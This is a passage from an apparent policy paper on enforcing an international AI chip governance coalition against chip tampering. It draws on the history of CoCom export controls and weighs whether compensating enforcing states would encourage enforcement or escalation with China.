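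The system would fail at once if the accused member could vote on the finding, or if the fund relied on that member's future contributions. A member under investigation should therefore lose its vote on that case, and its past contributions should stay in the fund. Even with these rules, it is hard to imagine the four governments punishing the United States in a group that the State Department convenes. They might take a milder step, such as publishing the inspectors' findings or refusing to help build more data centres until inspectors had returned.

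This is a serious problem for any treaty meant to include China, which would have little reason to accept inspections if it expected other states to penalise its breaches but respond to American ones with only mild criticism. A coalition that only wanted to police chips sold to China would not face this objection from its members, but it would be enforcing export controls rather than an agreement between equals.

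### What CoCom showed

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest historical test of whether allies keep to costly technology controls. The United States and its allies used it from 1950 to 1994 to limit sales of weapons and advanced technology to communist countries. It had no founding treaty. Officials met in Paris, usually in secret, and agreed on lists of controlled goods by unanimous vote. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block.

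CoCom lasted more than four decades, so allies can evidently accept some commercial losses for a long time, though American pressure contributed. A 1951 law let Washington cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, which is a high D in the participation condition. But presidents granted exemptions instead of cutting aid, probably because a rupture with an ally would have done more harm than the sale.

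CoCom members did not accept every control that the United States wanted. From the early 1950s the rules for China were stricter than those for the Soviet Union, but Britain stopped applying the stricter rules in 1957 and other members followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration dropped the measure after about five months. The pipeline ban was an American measure outside CoCom's agreed lists, so its failure shows the limits of American pressure more than the limits of CoCom.

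CoCom was worst at catching violations. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped make quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, under heavy American pressure. The next year, Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. CoCom had no inspectors to examine the machines and could not impose penalties itself.

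CoCom is encouraging evidence about K, the cost of enforcement, but much weaker evidence about L. The Soviet Union traded too little with the West to seriously harm most members' economies, whereas China is a leading trading partner of nearly every likely member of a chip governance coalition. CoCom's members also faced a common military threat that they took seriously. Chip tampering would unite governments in the same way only if they regarded uncontrolled AI development as a comparable danger, and some probably do not.

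### Would protection encourage enforcement or escalation?

The argument for protection is that it would change the decision of governments that already want to punish tampering. A minister who privately accepts the evidence but fears a mineral ban would have less reason to call the evidence inconclusive. Protection might also discourage tampering, because a state that expected a penalty would have less to gain from altering its chips. The coalition might then rarely have to pay compensation.

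But protection might also make a government careless. If partners bear half of the remaining loss, an enforcing state has less reason to wait for a second inspection or try quiet diplomacy. The accused state might respond by raising its threats, as in the invented example, or by expelling the inspectors. Expulsion would leave the coalition knowing less about that state's chips than before the penalty.

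China already describes Pax Silica as a hostile bloc. After the San Francisco Declaration, its foreign ministry warned against closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to 观察者网. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. This suggests that China would treat even a well-founded penalty as part of a wider campaign, which would make a strong reaction more likely, although Beijing might say the same about any American-led group.

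Joint threats carry most of the risk of escalation, because they can turn a dispute between two governments into one between blocs, but in the invented example stocks and compensation were not enough without them. A government that could raise s and c further would need the threats less. It would join without any joint threat if stocks and other suppliers averted two-thirds of the loss and partners repaid half of the rest. That may be achievable for gallium, which is cheap to store, but probably not for a company's factories in China.

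The coalition could also lower the risk by giving the accused state an easy way to end the dispute. Members could promise to lift the penalty within, say, 30 days if the state replaced the altered chips and readmitted inspectors. Complying would then do it little harm compared with a long trade war, and it would not have to admit that the tampering had been deliberate.
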